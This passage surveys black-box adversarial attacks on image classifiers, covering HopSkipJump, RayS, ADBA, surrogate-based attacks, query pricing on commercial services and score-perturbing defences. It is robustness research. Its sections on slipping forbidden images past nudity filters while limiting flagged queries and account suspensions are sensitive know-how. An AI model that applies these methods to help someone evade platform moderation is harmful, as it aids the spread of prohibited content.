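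With enough queries, the Boundary Attack finds changes about as small as those from white-box attacks. On ResNet-50 with 250 ImageNet images, its median squared L2 change was about a third larger than that of DeepFool and less than half that of the Carlini and Wagner attack. Both are white-box attacks, and DeepFool treats the boundary as flat. The Boundary Attack's weakness is that it needs many queries, because it makes no use of the proposals it rejects.

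### HopSkipJump: a gradient from yes-or-no answers

HopSkipJump, the 2019 attack by Chen and colleagues, makes use of those failures. A random change that restores the correct label shows that its direction leads back across the boundary, so the opposite direction probably leads away from it. Let φ(x′) be 1 if x′ has a wrong label (or the target label, in a targeted attack) and −1 otherwise. Each iteration has four steps:

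1. Run a binary search on the line between the current image and the original. Query the midpoint, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat until the image x sits just on the wrong-label side of the boundary.
2. Draw B random directions u_j of length 1, query x + δu_j for each, where δ is a small number, and average the results: g = (1/B) × Σ φ(x + δu_j) · u_j.
3. Move x in the direction of g. In iteration t, the first step to try is the distance to the original divided by √t. If the new image loses the wrong label, halve the step and try again.
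4. Run the binary search again to return to the boundary.

Multiplying by φ reverses every direction that leads back to the correct label, so all the vectors in the average point into the wrong-label region. Their components parallel to the boundary mostly cancel, so the average points roughly straight across the boundary, which is the direction of the gradient.

Here is one iteration in two dimensions, with the original at (0, 0) and a wrong label wherever 3a + 4b is greater than 50. The attack starts at (24, 7), and the binary search brings it to (12, 3.5). It then tests four directions. Moving right or up keeps the wrong label, while moving left or down restores the correct one. Reversing left and down and averaging all four directions gives (0.5, 0.5), which is 8 degrees from the true gradient direction, (3, 4). This is the first iteration, so the step is the full distance to the original,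 12.5.

| Stage | Position | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | (24, 7) | 25 |
| After the first binary search | (12, 3.5) | 12.5 |
| After the step along the estimated gradient | (20.8, 12.3) | 24.2 |
| After the second binary search | (9.3, 5.5) | 10.8 |
| Nearest point on the boundary | (6, 8) | 10 |

The step along the gradient nearly doubles the distance, but it lets the next binary search approach the original from a better angle.

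Real images have far more dimensions, so the estimate is much rougher. HopSkipJump starts with 100 random directions and increases the number in proportion to √t. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, 100 directions typically give a cosine of about 0.02 between the estimate and the true gradient. Knowing the exact slope along each direction would raise this only to about 0.026, so at the boundary a label is nearly as useful as a score. Each binary search for the boundary takes about 26 queries under the L2 norm. For an L∞ budget, the attack uses only the signs of g, and the binary search shrinks a box around the original until the image reaches the boundary, instead of searching along a line.

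Chen and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the attack converges to a point where the line from the original input meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest boundary point has this property, but other points can have it too. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the true gradient, that there are two classes, and that the margin is smooth with a gradient that stays away from zero on the boundary. It also requires the step size to shrink slightly faster than the 1/√t rate used in the attack. A second theorem shows that, at a point exactly on the boundary, the expected direction of the gradient estimate approaches the true gradient's direction as δ shrinks to zero. Neither theorem gives the number of queries that the full attack needs.

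HopSkipJump was much more efficient than Boundary Attack in tests. The table gives the median L∞ change each attack reached on 100 ImageNet images against ResNet-50.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.262 | 0.057 | 0.615 | 0.329 |
| 5,000 | 0.234 | 0.017 | 0.596 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 0.030 | 0.007 | 0.326 | 0.091 |

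On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump needed only 1,000 queries to get within 8/255 of the original for about 70% of images, while Boundary Attack needed 20,000. But in targeted attacks on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median change was still nearly twice the usual limit of 0.05 after 20,000 queries. Chen and colleagues suggest that the search may get stuck in a poor part of the boundary because it starts from an arbitrary photograph of the target class.

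### RayS: searching without a gradient

Under an L∞ budget, the strongest changes tend to move every value in the image up or down by the same amount, which is why Square Attack searches the corners of the box. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) applies this idea to label-only attacks. It considers only directions made up of a plus or minus sign for each value, and tries to find the direction d with the smallest g(d), the distance at which the label first changes.

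RayS starts with a plus sign everywhere. It flips the signs of the whole image, then of each half, each quarter, and so on, much as SignHunter does using scores. Its only setting to tune is the query budget.

Measuring g(d), the distance to the decision boundary in direction d, takes a binary search, but RayS rules out most directions with a single query. Suppose the best direction so far reaches a wrong label at a distance of 0.20. RayS flips one block of signs and queries the new direction at 0.20. If the label is correct there, it rejects the flip. If the label is wrong, the boundary in the new direction is closer than 0.20, and a binary search finds it, perhaps at 0.13. The attack succeeds once the distance is no more than ε. The single-query check assumes that a wrong label stays wrong further out, so RayS can reject a good direction if the correct label returns at a greater distance.

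Chen and Gu tested RayS on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. It succeeded on 99.8% of images against ResNet-50, with a mean of 574 queries and a median of 296, and on 98.9% against Inception v3, with a mean of 748 and a median of 370. Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, averaged 73 queries on ResNet-50 and 197 on Inception v3. RayS therefore needed about eight times as many queries on ResNet-50 and four times as many on Inception v3. This gap between untargeted attacks with and without scores is far smaller than the gap in the targeted tests by Ilyas and colleagues.

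The comparison with HopSkipJump is less clear. Chen and Gu report that HopSkipJump succeeded on only 19.9% of images against ResNet-50 within 10,000 queries. In the original HopSkipJump paper, the median change was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so the attack must have met the 0.05 limit on at least half of the images. Those tests used only 100 images from ten classes, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. CIFAR-10 probably gives a fairer comparison, because Chen and Gu found both attacks successful there on nearly every image at ε = 0.031. RayS had a smaller lead on that dataset, with a median of 344 queries against HopSkipJump's 714.

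### SignFlip: random flips

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced SignFlip in *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip*. The attack also searches over signs, but flips them at random. After an initial binary search, each iteration takes only two queries.

The first query tests a smaller change. The attack adds a little random noise, shrinks the largest allowed change by about 1/255, clips every value to the new limit, and keeps the result if the label is still wrong. The second query tests a different pattern of signs. The attack flips the signs of about 0.1% of the values, which leaves the size of the change the same, and keeps the result if the label is still wrong. Every ten iterations, the attack makes each kind of adjustment larger if more than 70% of recent attempts succeeded and smaller if fewer than 30% did.

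Shrinking the change moves the image back towards its correct class, and the flips can partly offset this. The attacker can see only whether a flip restored the correct label, not whether it helped. Even so, the pattern of signs gradually becomes more like that of a strong white-box attack. In a targeted test on 100 ImageNet images, only 24.2% of the flips kept the target label, compared with 49.3% of the shrinking steps.

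In another test, on CIFAR-10, random changes at the corners of the box fooled the classifier on 43.0% of attempts, compared with 18.2% for random changes from anywhere inside the box, which supports searching over signs. The SignFlip paper also shows two example runs of the full attack against Tencent's face-verification service, which reached an L∞ change of 0.062 after 262 and 432 queries. The attack can therefore work on a deployed system, but two examples are too few to estimate its success rate.

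### ADBA: comparing directions without measuring them

RayS needs about ten queries to measure a boundary distance to within 0.001. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these by finding only which of two directions has the closer boundary. Suppose the current best distance is 0.20, and two new directions have boundaries at 0.15 and 0.08, which the attacker doesn't know. Both give a wrong label at 0.20, so ADBA tries 0.10. At 0.10, the first direction gives the correct label and the second gives a wrong one, so the second has the closer boundary. The comparison takes four queries, and 0.10 becomes the new best distance, although the true boundary is at 0.08.

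If the model predicts the correct label in both directions at the current best distance, ADBA drops both after two queries. If both directions give the same result at a later test distance, ADBA tries another distance, further out or closer in.

A refined version, ADBA-md, tests the two directions at the median of the likely boundary distances, which Wang and colleagues estimated from earlier measurements. A round settles the comparison if exactly one direction gives a wrong label. If each direction independently has a chance a of giving a wrong label at the test distance, the chance that exactly one does is 2a(1 − a). This reaches its maximum of one half when a is one half, as it is at the median. A comparison should then take two rounds on average, or four queries. In practice it took between 3.4 and 3.9 queries, depending on the network.

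The table shows their results on 1,000 ImageNet images per network, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the success rate, then the mean number of queries, with the median in brackets.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 12.7%, 1,220 (401) | 21.9%, 734 (358) | 18.8%, 997 (422) |
| RayS | 98.8%, 1,244 (721) | 98.8%, 672 (339) | 98.8%, 1,005 (414) |
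| ADBA | 99.1%, 794 (332) | 99.8%, 449 (149) | 98.9%, 694 (202) |
| ADBA-md | 99.5%, 686 (273) | 99.8%, 377 (148) | 99.7%, 629 (188) |

ADBA-md's median query count is less than half that of RayS, and its success rate is equal or higher. The RayS query counts for ResNet-50 are more than twice those Chen and Gu reported under the same limits. Query counts evidently depend on details such as which images or which trained copy of the network is used, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies.

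### A better starting direction

RayS and ADBA both start with a plus sign everywhere, regardless of the image. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with a pattern based on the mix of coarse and fine detail in the original image. On ResNet-50, the average L∞ distance to the decision boundary in the starting direction was 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA and 0.518 for RayS. The paper's attack, DPAttack, then flips connected patches of equal signs instead of fixed blocks, so it doesn't break up the pattern.

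The table shows success rates on 200 ImageNet images against ResNet-50, at ε = 0.05. The DPAttack figures are for the version that chooses the scale of its starting pattern separately for each image, which takes about 15 queries.

| Query limit | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
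| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The better start matters most when the attacker has few queries. With 5,000 queries, three of the four attacks succeed on every image, but with 50, DPAttack succeeds more than twice as often as ADBA. With the 5,000-query limit, DPAttack uses 180 queries on average, with a median of 39. Square Attack, which sees the scores, averaged 73 with a median of 11 on the same type of network. Hiding the scores therefore gives undefended classifiers much less protection against untargeted attacks than it did in 2018.

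Liu and colleagues also help explain why flipping signs works. They prove that, with enough queries, searches like RayS can match a white-box attack that takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, the direction found by RayS became more similar to the gradient's signs as the search went on, even though RayS never computes a gradient.

### Targeted attacks are still hard

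DPAttack's starting pattern carries no information about any particular wrong class, and Liu and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work. The first obstacle for a targeted attack is finding a direction that reaches the target class at any distance. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how rare such directions are. They moved an ImageNet photograph in the direction given by the signs of the difference between it and a second image. The photograph reached the target class in 0.5% of cases when the second image was randomly chosen from outside that class, and in 10.1% when it came from the target class.

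GuidedRay therefore starts with a photograph of the target class and makes varied copies of it by rotating, cropping, recolouring or adding noise. Each copy gives a direction, which the attack tests with one query. Once a direction reaches the target class, GuidedRay uses the RayS search to find directions in which the boundary is closer.

On CIFAR-10, at ε = 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded on 31.3% of images within 1,000 queries and 81.0% within 5,000. Within 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 51.8% and RayS on 38.9%. On ImageNet, Yuan and colleagues allowed a much larger change, ε = 0.2, which lets every colour value change by up to 51 on a scale of 0 to 255. GuidedRay still succeeded on only 40.2% of images within 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump on 35.5%, and RayS on none. Giving GuidedRay 30 photographs of the target class instead of one raised its success rate to 77.4%.

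## What attacks cost under realistic conditions

Researchers usually attack networks on their own computers, where an extra thousand queries costs almost nothing. A commercial service charges for each query and limits how many a customer can send per minute, so an attack that looks efficient in the laboratory can be slow or expensive in practice. A website that uses a classifier to screen uploads may also suspend accounts that submit forbidden images.

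### Prices and waiting times

In 2018, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500, according to Ilyas and colleagues. *Transferability of White-box Perturbations* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists typical prices of $0.30 to $1.50 per 1,000 requests, with limits of 120 to 1,800 requests per minute. The table applies these figures to the median query counts from the 2018 targeted attacks on Inception v3, ignoring free allowances.

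| What the attacker sees | Median queries | Cost at the 2018 price | Cost at 2024 prices | Time at 2024 rate limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 11,550 | $28 | $3.50 to $17 | 6 minutes to 1.6 hours |
| Top label and its score | 49,624 | $119 | $15 to $74 | 28 minutes to 6.9 hours |
| Top label only | 2.7 million | $6,480 | $810 to $4,050 | 25 hours to 16 days |

These costs are for altering a single image. In 2018, hiding the model's scores made a targeted attack too expensive for most purposes, but newer attacks are much cheaper. Square Attack averaged 4,584 queries in targeted attacks on the same network, which would cost at most $7 at 2024 prices. The refined version of ADBA, which uses only labels, averaged 377 queries in untargeted attacks on Inception v3, which would cost at most 57 cents.

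Targeted label-only attacks remain difficult, but money is no longer the main obstacle. GuidedRay usually failed even when allowed 5,000 queries per ImageNet photograph, which would cost at most $7.50.

### The attack on Google Cloud Vision

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision. They tried to make the service label a photograph of two skiers "dog" instead of "skiing" and "ski". The service had no public list of labels, the number of labels it returned varied from image to image, and its confidence scores did not behave like probabilities.

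The attack started from a photograph of a dog. The final image looked like the skiers, but the service's top label for it was "dog", with a score of 91%. The service also returned "snow", "winter" and "ice", so the attack added a false label without removing all the correct ones. The perturbation budget was ε = 0.1, twice the budget in the laboratory tests.

In *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019) estimate that this one image took about 20,000 queries, which would have cost about $26 at 2019 prices. They repeated the attack on the same photograph using surrogate models and needed about 500 queries, or $0.60.

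Google had retrained its model by March 2019, and the 2018 image no longer fooled it. Juuti and colleagues needed about 400 queries at ε = 0.05 in January 2019, but about 500 in May, even at the larger budget of ε = 0.1. An adversarial example for a commercial service may therefore stop working after an update, and the attacker then has to pay for a new one. Both attacks used a single photograph, so they show that such an attack is possible but not how often it succeeds.

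### How surrogate models save queries

The simplest way to use a surrogate is to try a transfer attack first. If it works, the attack has used only one query. If it fails, the altered image may still be closer to the decision boundary than the original, and a query attack can start from that image.

An attacker can also use the surrogate's gradient to choose which directions to search. In an image with 268,203 values, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.002 with the target's gradient. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.1 would still be a poor match, but the NES method would need about 2,700 pairs of queries to estimate one of the same quality.

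Suya and colleagues describe another approach, in which the attacker uses the target's outputs to improve the surrogates. The attacker can retrain a surrogate on those outputs or give more weight to the surrogates whose outputs best match the target's.

PRISM, the attack that Juuti and colleagues used on Google Cloud Vision, starts with a photograph of the target class and moves it towards the original, as the 2018 attack does. But it computes every step on about ten surrogate models, and normally sends its first query only when the image is within the perturbation budget. Waiting that long was too optimistic against Google's service, whose labels and training data differed from those of the surrogates, so Juuti and colleagues also queried every intermediate image.

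One version of PRISM randomly selects surrogates at each step. In laboratory tests on 100 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 and only the top label and score visible, it reached the target class for 75% of images on Inception v3 (median 14 queries) and 96% on ResNet-152 (median 11 queries). The 2018 attack succeeded on none of the images within 1,000 queries. With a limit of 100,000, it succeeded on about 90% but needed an average of roughly 29,000 to 44,000 queries, depending on the network.

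Much of this advantage depends on having a surrogate similar to the target. When the target was VGG-16, adding its close relative VGG-11 to the surrogates raised the success rate from 54% to 85%. The surrogates for Inception v3 included no close relative, which may help explain the lower success rate there. Juuti and colleagues therefore recommend starting with surrogates and switching to a purely query-based attack when the surrogates fail. This combination succeeded on 94% of images against Inception v3, but the difficult images raised the average to 13,477 queries.

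Shen and colleagues apply surrogates to label-only attacks. Their Dispersed Sampling Attack (DSA) repeats these steps:

1. Add random noise to the original image.
2. Choose a surrogate, favouring those whose adversarial examples have already fooled the target.
3. Choose a limit on the size of the change, no larger than the smallest change that has worked so far.
4. Run a white-box attack on the surrogate within that limit, and send the result to the target.
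5. If the target gives a wrong label and the change is smaller than before, keep the new image.

The noise matters because white-box attacks on slightly different starting images produce different changes, only some of which transfer to the target. If the change is still too large after about 100 attempts per surrogate, a conventional label-only attack tries to shrink it further.

On commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, DSA succeeded about 90% of the time with an average of about 200 queries, which would cost 6 to 30 cents per image at typical 2024 prices. In laboratory tests with an L∞ budget of 16/255, it succeeded on 91% to 97% of ImageNet images, depending on the network, and averaged 137 to 386 queries. Those averages count each failure as the full 4,000 queries allowed, which implies that successful attacks averaged about 13 to 29 queries.

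The laboratory surrogates were trained on the same images as the target, an advantage an attacker is unlikely to have against a commercial service. The results on the four services are therefore better evidence of what a real attacker could do. Shen and colleagues leave targeted attacks on ImageNet to future work.

### Which attacks lead, and what makes a target difficult

BlackboxBench, which tests 16 score-based and 13 label-only attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, also finds that surrogates help. Zheng and colleagues ran each attack in targeted and untargeted form under both L∞ and L2 budgets. CISA, which uses a surrogate to approximate the target's gradient, was the best label-only attack in all four combinations. RayS was the best label-only attack based on random search.

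MCG was the best score-based attack, closely followed by PRGF, which also uses surrogate models. Both still outperformed Square Attack and SignHunter when the perturbation budget was small. However, the budget can matter more than the choice of attack. At 1/255, no score-based attack succeeded on more than 31% of images, while at 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% and every other score-based attack succeeded on all of them.

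Some images, typically those far from the decision boundary, resisted every attack or required thousands of queries. Averages over 1,000 images hardly changed when Zheng and colleagues drew five different samples, but the number of queries needed for individual images varied widely. An attacker who can choose among several photographs can pick an easy one, but altering one particular photograph may take far more queries than average.

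The difficulty of an attack also depends on the network it targets. Zheng and colleagues measured difficulty by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate. By this measure, Inception v3 was sometimes at least as hard to attack as the newer ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, for example with Bandits. They suggest that the two newer networks resist most attacks better because their regions for each class are larger and less fragmented. This explanation is tentative because they mapped these regions for only three images.

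None of the networks in the benchmark, including the newer ones, resisted white-box attacks, in which the attacker computes gradients from the target network itself. Adversarial examples therefore existed within the perturbation budget, and the newer designs only made them harder to find through queries.

### Unequal comparisons between attacks

An attack that uses surrogate models should need fewer queries than one that doesn't, so comparing their query counts is weak evidence of which search method is better. Suya and colleagues found many such comparisons in their survey. They argue that researchers should give every attack the same information and adapt older attacks to use it.

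Suya and colleagues tested this on ODS-RGF, an attack that uses surrogates to choose search directions. Its inventors had reported that it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest possible way. They built adversarial examples on the surrogates, tried them on the target, and ran Square Attack only on the images where those examples failed.

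| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack without surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after trying the surrogates' examples | 100% | 117 |

The simple combination needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. In this test, most of the benefit of surrogates came from successfully attacking the easy images with a single query each, and the more elaborate use of their gradients was much less efficient. Suya and colleagues had published the idea behind the combination before ODS-RGF appeared, so the ODS-RGF paper could have included it as a baseline.

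The survey by Suya and colleagues also found that research has neglected some of the most realistic conditions. It found only one attack designed for services that return just the top few scores, the 2018 method by Ilyas and colleagues. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to use only the top label and its score, and ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries. The adapted version clearly beat the 2018 method as the number of queries grew, but SignFlip, which doesn't use the score, did better than both for most query limits.

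An attacker who sees the top score can always ignore it and run SignFlip, so this result means that the attacks designed to use the top score are inefficient. Published results for this setting therefore probably understate what an attacker can do. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded on about 20% of images, while attacks that see every score succeeded on nearly all of them. A good attack that uses the top score should succeed at a rate between the two.

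Suya and colleagues recommend reporting local computing time as well as the number of queries. Surrogates reduce queries partly by moving work to the attacker's own computer. DSA, for example, runs a complete white-box attack before each query. The local computing required can be modest. Juuti and colleagues chose as many surrogates as would fit on a consumer graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory.

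### When a query can cost an account

Queries to a filter that screens uploads for nudity do not all carry the same risk for the attacker, so a single price per query does not fit them. An attacker trying to get a forbidden picture past the filter can upload altered copies until one appears on the site. Each blocked copy may count as a violation of the site's rules, while harmless-looking uploads attract little attention.

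Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call a query "flagged" if the model assigns it to a forbidden class. They propose measuring an attack by its total cost:

cost = Q_total × c_0 + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Here Q_total is the total number of queries, c_0 is the base cost of each, Q_flagged is the number flagged, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each flagged query. At the time, Facebook stopped users from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let them upload 1,000 photographs to a single album. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from rules like these that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. This is an educated guess, since platforms publish few details of how they respond to violations.

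Existing label-only attacks send many flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues tested attacks on ImageNet with ResNet-50, treating each image's original label as the forbidden class. The table shows the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a given median distance from the original image.

| Attack | Distance reached | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | L∞ of 8/255 | 328 | 244 (74%) |
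| HopSkipJump | L∞ of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| HopSkipJump | L2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| Boundary Attack | L2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |

Binary search is one source of flagged queries, because about half of its queries fall on the forbidden side of the boundary. An attacker can instead start from the unflagged image and move towards the original in small steps until a query is flagged.

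If the attacker divides the line between the two images into 1,000 steps, binary search finds the boundary in about 10 queries, about five of which are flagged. Moving one step at a time takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. A compromise is to move about 32 steps at a time until a query is flagged, then search that last interval one step at a time. This takes at most about 64 queries, two of which are flagged.

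RayS can avoid even more flagged queries because it doesn't always need the exact distance. The modified version stops searching once the new distance is at least 10% shorter than the previous best, often before any query is flagged. On ImageNet, it reduced flagged queries by a factor of 2.4 but sent 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. Based on the median counts, that is about 140 fewer flagged queries and about 200 more unflagged ones, which benefits the attacker if a flagged query is at least 1.5 times as bad for them as an unflagged one. A version with coarse and fine steps sent fewer queries of both kinds than the original RayS.

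Attacks under an L2 budget are harder to improve. HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to test random directions at the boundary, and about half of these are flagged whatever the attacker does. Debenedetti and colleagues instead measured the distance to the boundary in each direction, using small steps. Their changes reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3 across the attacks they modified, with the largest reduction for OPT, an older and less efficient attack. The modified HopSkipJump sent the fewest flagged queries, but on ImageNet it sent about 1,400 times as many unflagged queries as the original.

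For a typical image, the change saves about 340 flagged queries but adds 1.1 million unflagged ones. It is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs more than 3,000 times as much as an unflagged one. That ratio is within the range that Debenedetti and colleagues estimate, but it is far from certain that the real ratio is that high.

They also tested RayS on a commercial nudity detector, using 200 ImageNet images. The detector accepted only ordinary image files, whose colour values are whole numbers, so the attack could not make the tiny adjustments that laboratory versions rely on. RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a median L∞ change of 32/255, while the modified version needed 311, with 79 flagged. These changes were noticeable, but the images still showed the same content.

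If a platform blocked each account after seven violations, the modified attack would use up about 12 accounts per image and the original about 25. These figures are projections, because the detector in the test charged the same for every query and did not penalise flagged ones. They also leave out defences that look for series of similar queries.

### Pricing both kinds of query

Debenedetti and colleagues mostly did not count unflagged queries against the attacker. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that a million unflagged queries may still be a burden. Their example is X, which allows each account 2,400 posts a day and, they assume, suspends an account after ten violations. An attack with 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones would lose 10 accounts to suspension, but it would need about 400 accounts to send the unflagged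 queries in one day. Over ten days, about 40 accounts would be enough, so the burden of unflagged queries depends on how quickly the attacker needs the result.

Salmani and colleagues therefore let the attacker choose how many unflagged queries a flagged query counts as. If this number is c, the search tests the point 1/(c + 1) of the way through the remaining interval, measured from the unflagged end. When c is 1, this is ordinary binary search. As c grows, the search approaches the small steps used by Debenedetti and colleagues.

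With c = 9, for example, the search tests a point one tenth of the way along the interval. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, the query has a 10% chance of being flagged. The expected cost is then the same from flagged answers (0.1 × 9 = 0.9) as from unflagged ones (0.9 × 1 = 0.9). At c = 1,000, binary search costs about 2.5 times as much as this method.

The same idea reduces the number of flagged queries HopSkipJump needs to estimate the gradient. The attacker tests random directions around a point slightly inside the unflagged region, rather than on the boundary, so fewer queries land in the flagged region. The rarer flagged answers then get more weight in the average. If 90% of the answers are unflagged, each flagged answer gets nine times the weight of an unflagged one.

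Salmani and colleagues tested these changes by giving each version of an attack the same total query budget and measuring perturbations by L2 distance. When each flagged query counted as two unflagged ones, the modified HopSkipJump reached a median perturbation of 2.13 on one of the ImageNet networks, only slightly smaller than the original's 2.24. When each counted as 1,000, the median was 12.3 for the modified attack and 23.7 for the original. The changes also improved three other attacks. All four modified attacks beat the version of HopSkipJump by Debenedetti and colleagues when each flagged query counted as 10,000 or more unflagged ones, and even when only flagged queries counted.

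The gradient method assumes that the boundary is almost flat near the current image, which may not hold for every model. The attacker also has to estimate the cost ratio before starting, which is harder when the platform keeps its penalties secret.

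## Defences that disturb or detect the queries

A service can resist query attacks without changing its classifier. It can alter the scores it returns to mislead the attacker's search, or it can detect and block series of similar images. Both methods make adversarial examples harder to find but do not remove them, which would require changing the labels the classifier gives to altered images within the perturbation budget.

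Fu and colleagues tested their Dashed Line Defense, which changes the returned scores but never the predicted label. Under Square Attack, an ImageNet classifier had a robust accuracy of 1.6% without the defence and 72.3% with it. Because the labels are unchanged, both versions have the same adversarial examples and the same true robust accuracy, which is at most 1.6%. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can still compute gradients, and a transfer attacker doesn't need the scores.

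### How noise misleads a search

Suppose the attacker's best image so far has a true margin of 0.50 and a new candidate has 0.49. Without a defence, the attacker sees the drop of 0.01 and keeps the candidate. If the service adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every margin, the two might come back as 0.47 and 0.53, and the attacker would discard a real improvement. The noise in the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of about 0.07, seven times the true drop, so the attacker makes the right choice only 56% of the time.

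A reading that is too low harms the attack more. If noise lowers the best image's measured margin to 0.40, the attacker compares every later candidate with 0.40 and has only about a 4% chance of accepting one whose true margin is 0.49.

The attacker can send the same image several times and average the answers. Averaging 100 answers per image raises the share of correct choices from 56% to 92%, but uses 100 times as many queries. *Random Logit Scaling* tested this against an older defence that adds slight noise to each input image. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack's success rate rose from 57% with single answers to 97% with 25 answers per image. Noise in the image can also change the predicted label, and here it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.8 percentage points.

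### Three defences from 2026

Three newer defences change the scores but keep the top label, so they do not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. The table shows Square Attack's success rate at ε = 0.05. The last column gives the best result for an attacker who adapts to the defence. The networks and query limits differ, so the defences cannot be ranked from these figures.

| Defence | Test | No defence | With defence | Attacker adapts |
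|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashed Line Defense | WideResNet-50, ImageNet, 2,500 queries | 98% | 28% | 39% |
| Random Logit Scaling | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 10,000 queries | 100% | 43% | 76% |
| Gradient confusion | ViT-B/16, ImageNet, 1,000 queries | 98% | 34% | 30% |

Dashed Line Defense responds to a weakness in a 2022 method called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA). Over parts of its range, AAA makes the returned margin rise when the true margin falls. An attacker can defeat this by reversing the search direction whenever progress stalls. On WideResNet-50, this tactic cut robust accuracy under the simplest version of AAA from 73.4% to 22.2%.

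Fu and colleagues therefore mix both directions. They divide the range of true margins into intervals of length 6, using raw scores, which can be far above 1. Each interval consists of strips 0.12 wide that alternate between two formulas. For a true margin L in an interval that starts at b, the returned margin is one of these:

upper branch: b + 1.8 + 0.7 × (L − b)

lower branch: b + 1.8 − 0.3 × (L − b)

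On the upper branch, the returned margin falls with the true one. On the lower branch, it rises as the true margin falls. A search might go like this:

| True margin | Branch | Returned margin | Attacker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.9 | Upper | 9.83 | Starts here |
| 8.8 | Lower | 6.96 | Keeps it |
| 8.3 | Lower | 7.11 | Discards it, though it is better |
| 7.0 | Upper | 8.50 | Discards it, though it is much better |

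After the second query, the attacker can make progress only through a single change that takes the true margin below 6. Within this interval, every image that returns less than 6.96 has a higher true margin, which is worse for the attacker.

Fu and colleagues prove a limit on how often the ordinary search can succeed against a version of the defence that picks the branch at random. If the original margin is at least 6, every step changes it by less than 0.5, and each branch is equally likely, the attack's chance of success is at most 1 in 2,048, even with unlimited queries. Square Attack still succeeded on 28% of images against the actual defence, so many images evidently do not meet these conditions.

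The adaptive result in the table comes from a version of Square Attack that sometimes accepts a worse image to escape such traps. It succeeded on 39% of images with the defence, but on only 42% without it, compared with 98% for the ordinary attack. Because it performs so badly against an undefended model, its result is little evidence of what a good adaptive attack could do. Within an interval, the upper branch returns at least b + 1.8 and the lower branch at most that, so the two never overlap. An attacker who knew the settings could therefore, in principle, work out the true margin, but Fu and colleagues did not test such an attacker. They used only Square Attack, because the other attacks they tried were too weak to give meaningful results.

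Random Logit Scaling multiplies all the raw scores by a new random number m for each query. This keeps the classes in the same order but raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power m. For example, if a two-class model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, the service returns 55% and 45% when m = 0.5, and 88% and 12% when m = 5.

The stronger version draws m from between 0.5 and 1,000. About 99% of draws are above 10, and for those the service gives this photograph at least 98% "cat", so most answers contain little more than the label. This is a serious limitation because the best untargeted label-only attacks now need only hundreds of queries per image. *Random Logit Scaling* describes the method as having limited effect on such attacks.

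The stronger version reduced the success rates of score-based attacks on ImageNet with up to 10,000 queries. Square Attack's rate fell from 100% to 49%, SignHunter's from 100% to 21%, and NES's from 99% to 57%. NES may have remained the most successful because it combines 60 samples in each gradient estimate, which averages out some of the randomness. When the perturbation budget doubled to ε = 0.1, Square Attack succeeded on 87% of images. The defence also makes the model's scores less reliable for legitimate users. On CIFAR-10, the typical gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points.

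Averaging ten answers per image barely helped the attacker on CIFAR-10, but averaging 25 raised the success rate to 76%. The successful attacks took 889 queries on average, about eight times as many as against the undefended model. The defence therefore mainly slows down an attacker who can make that many queries.

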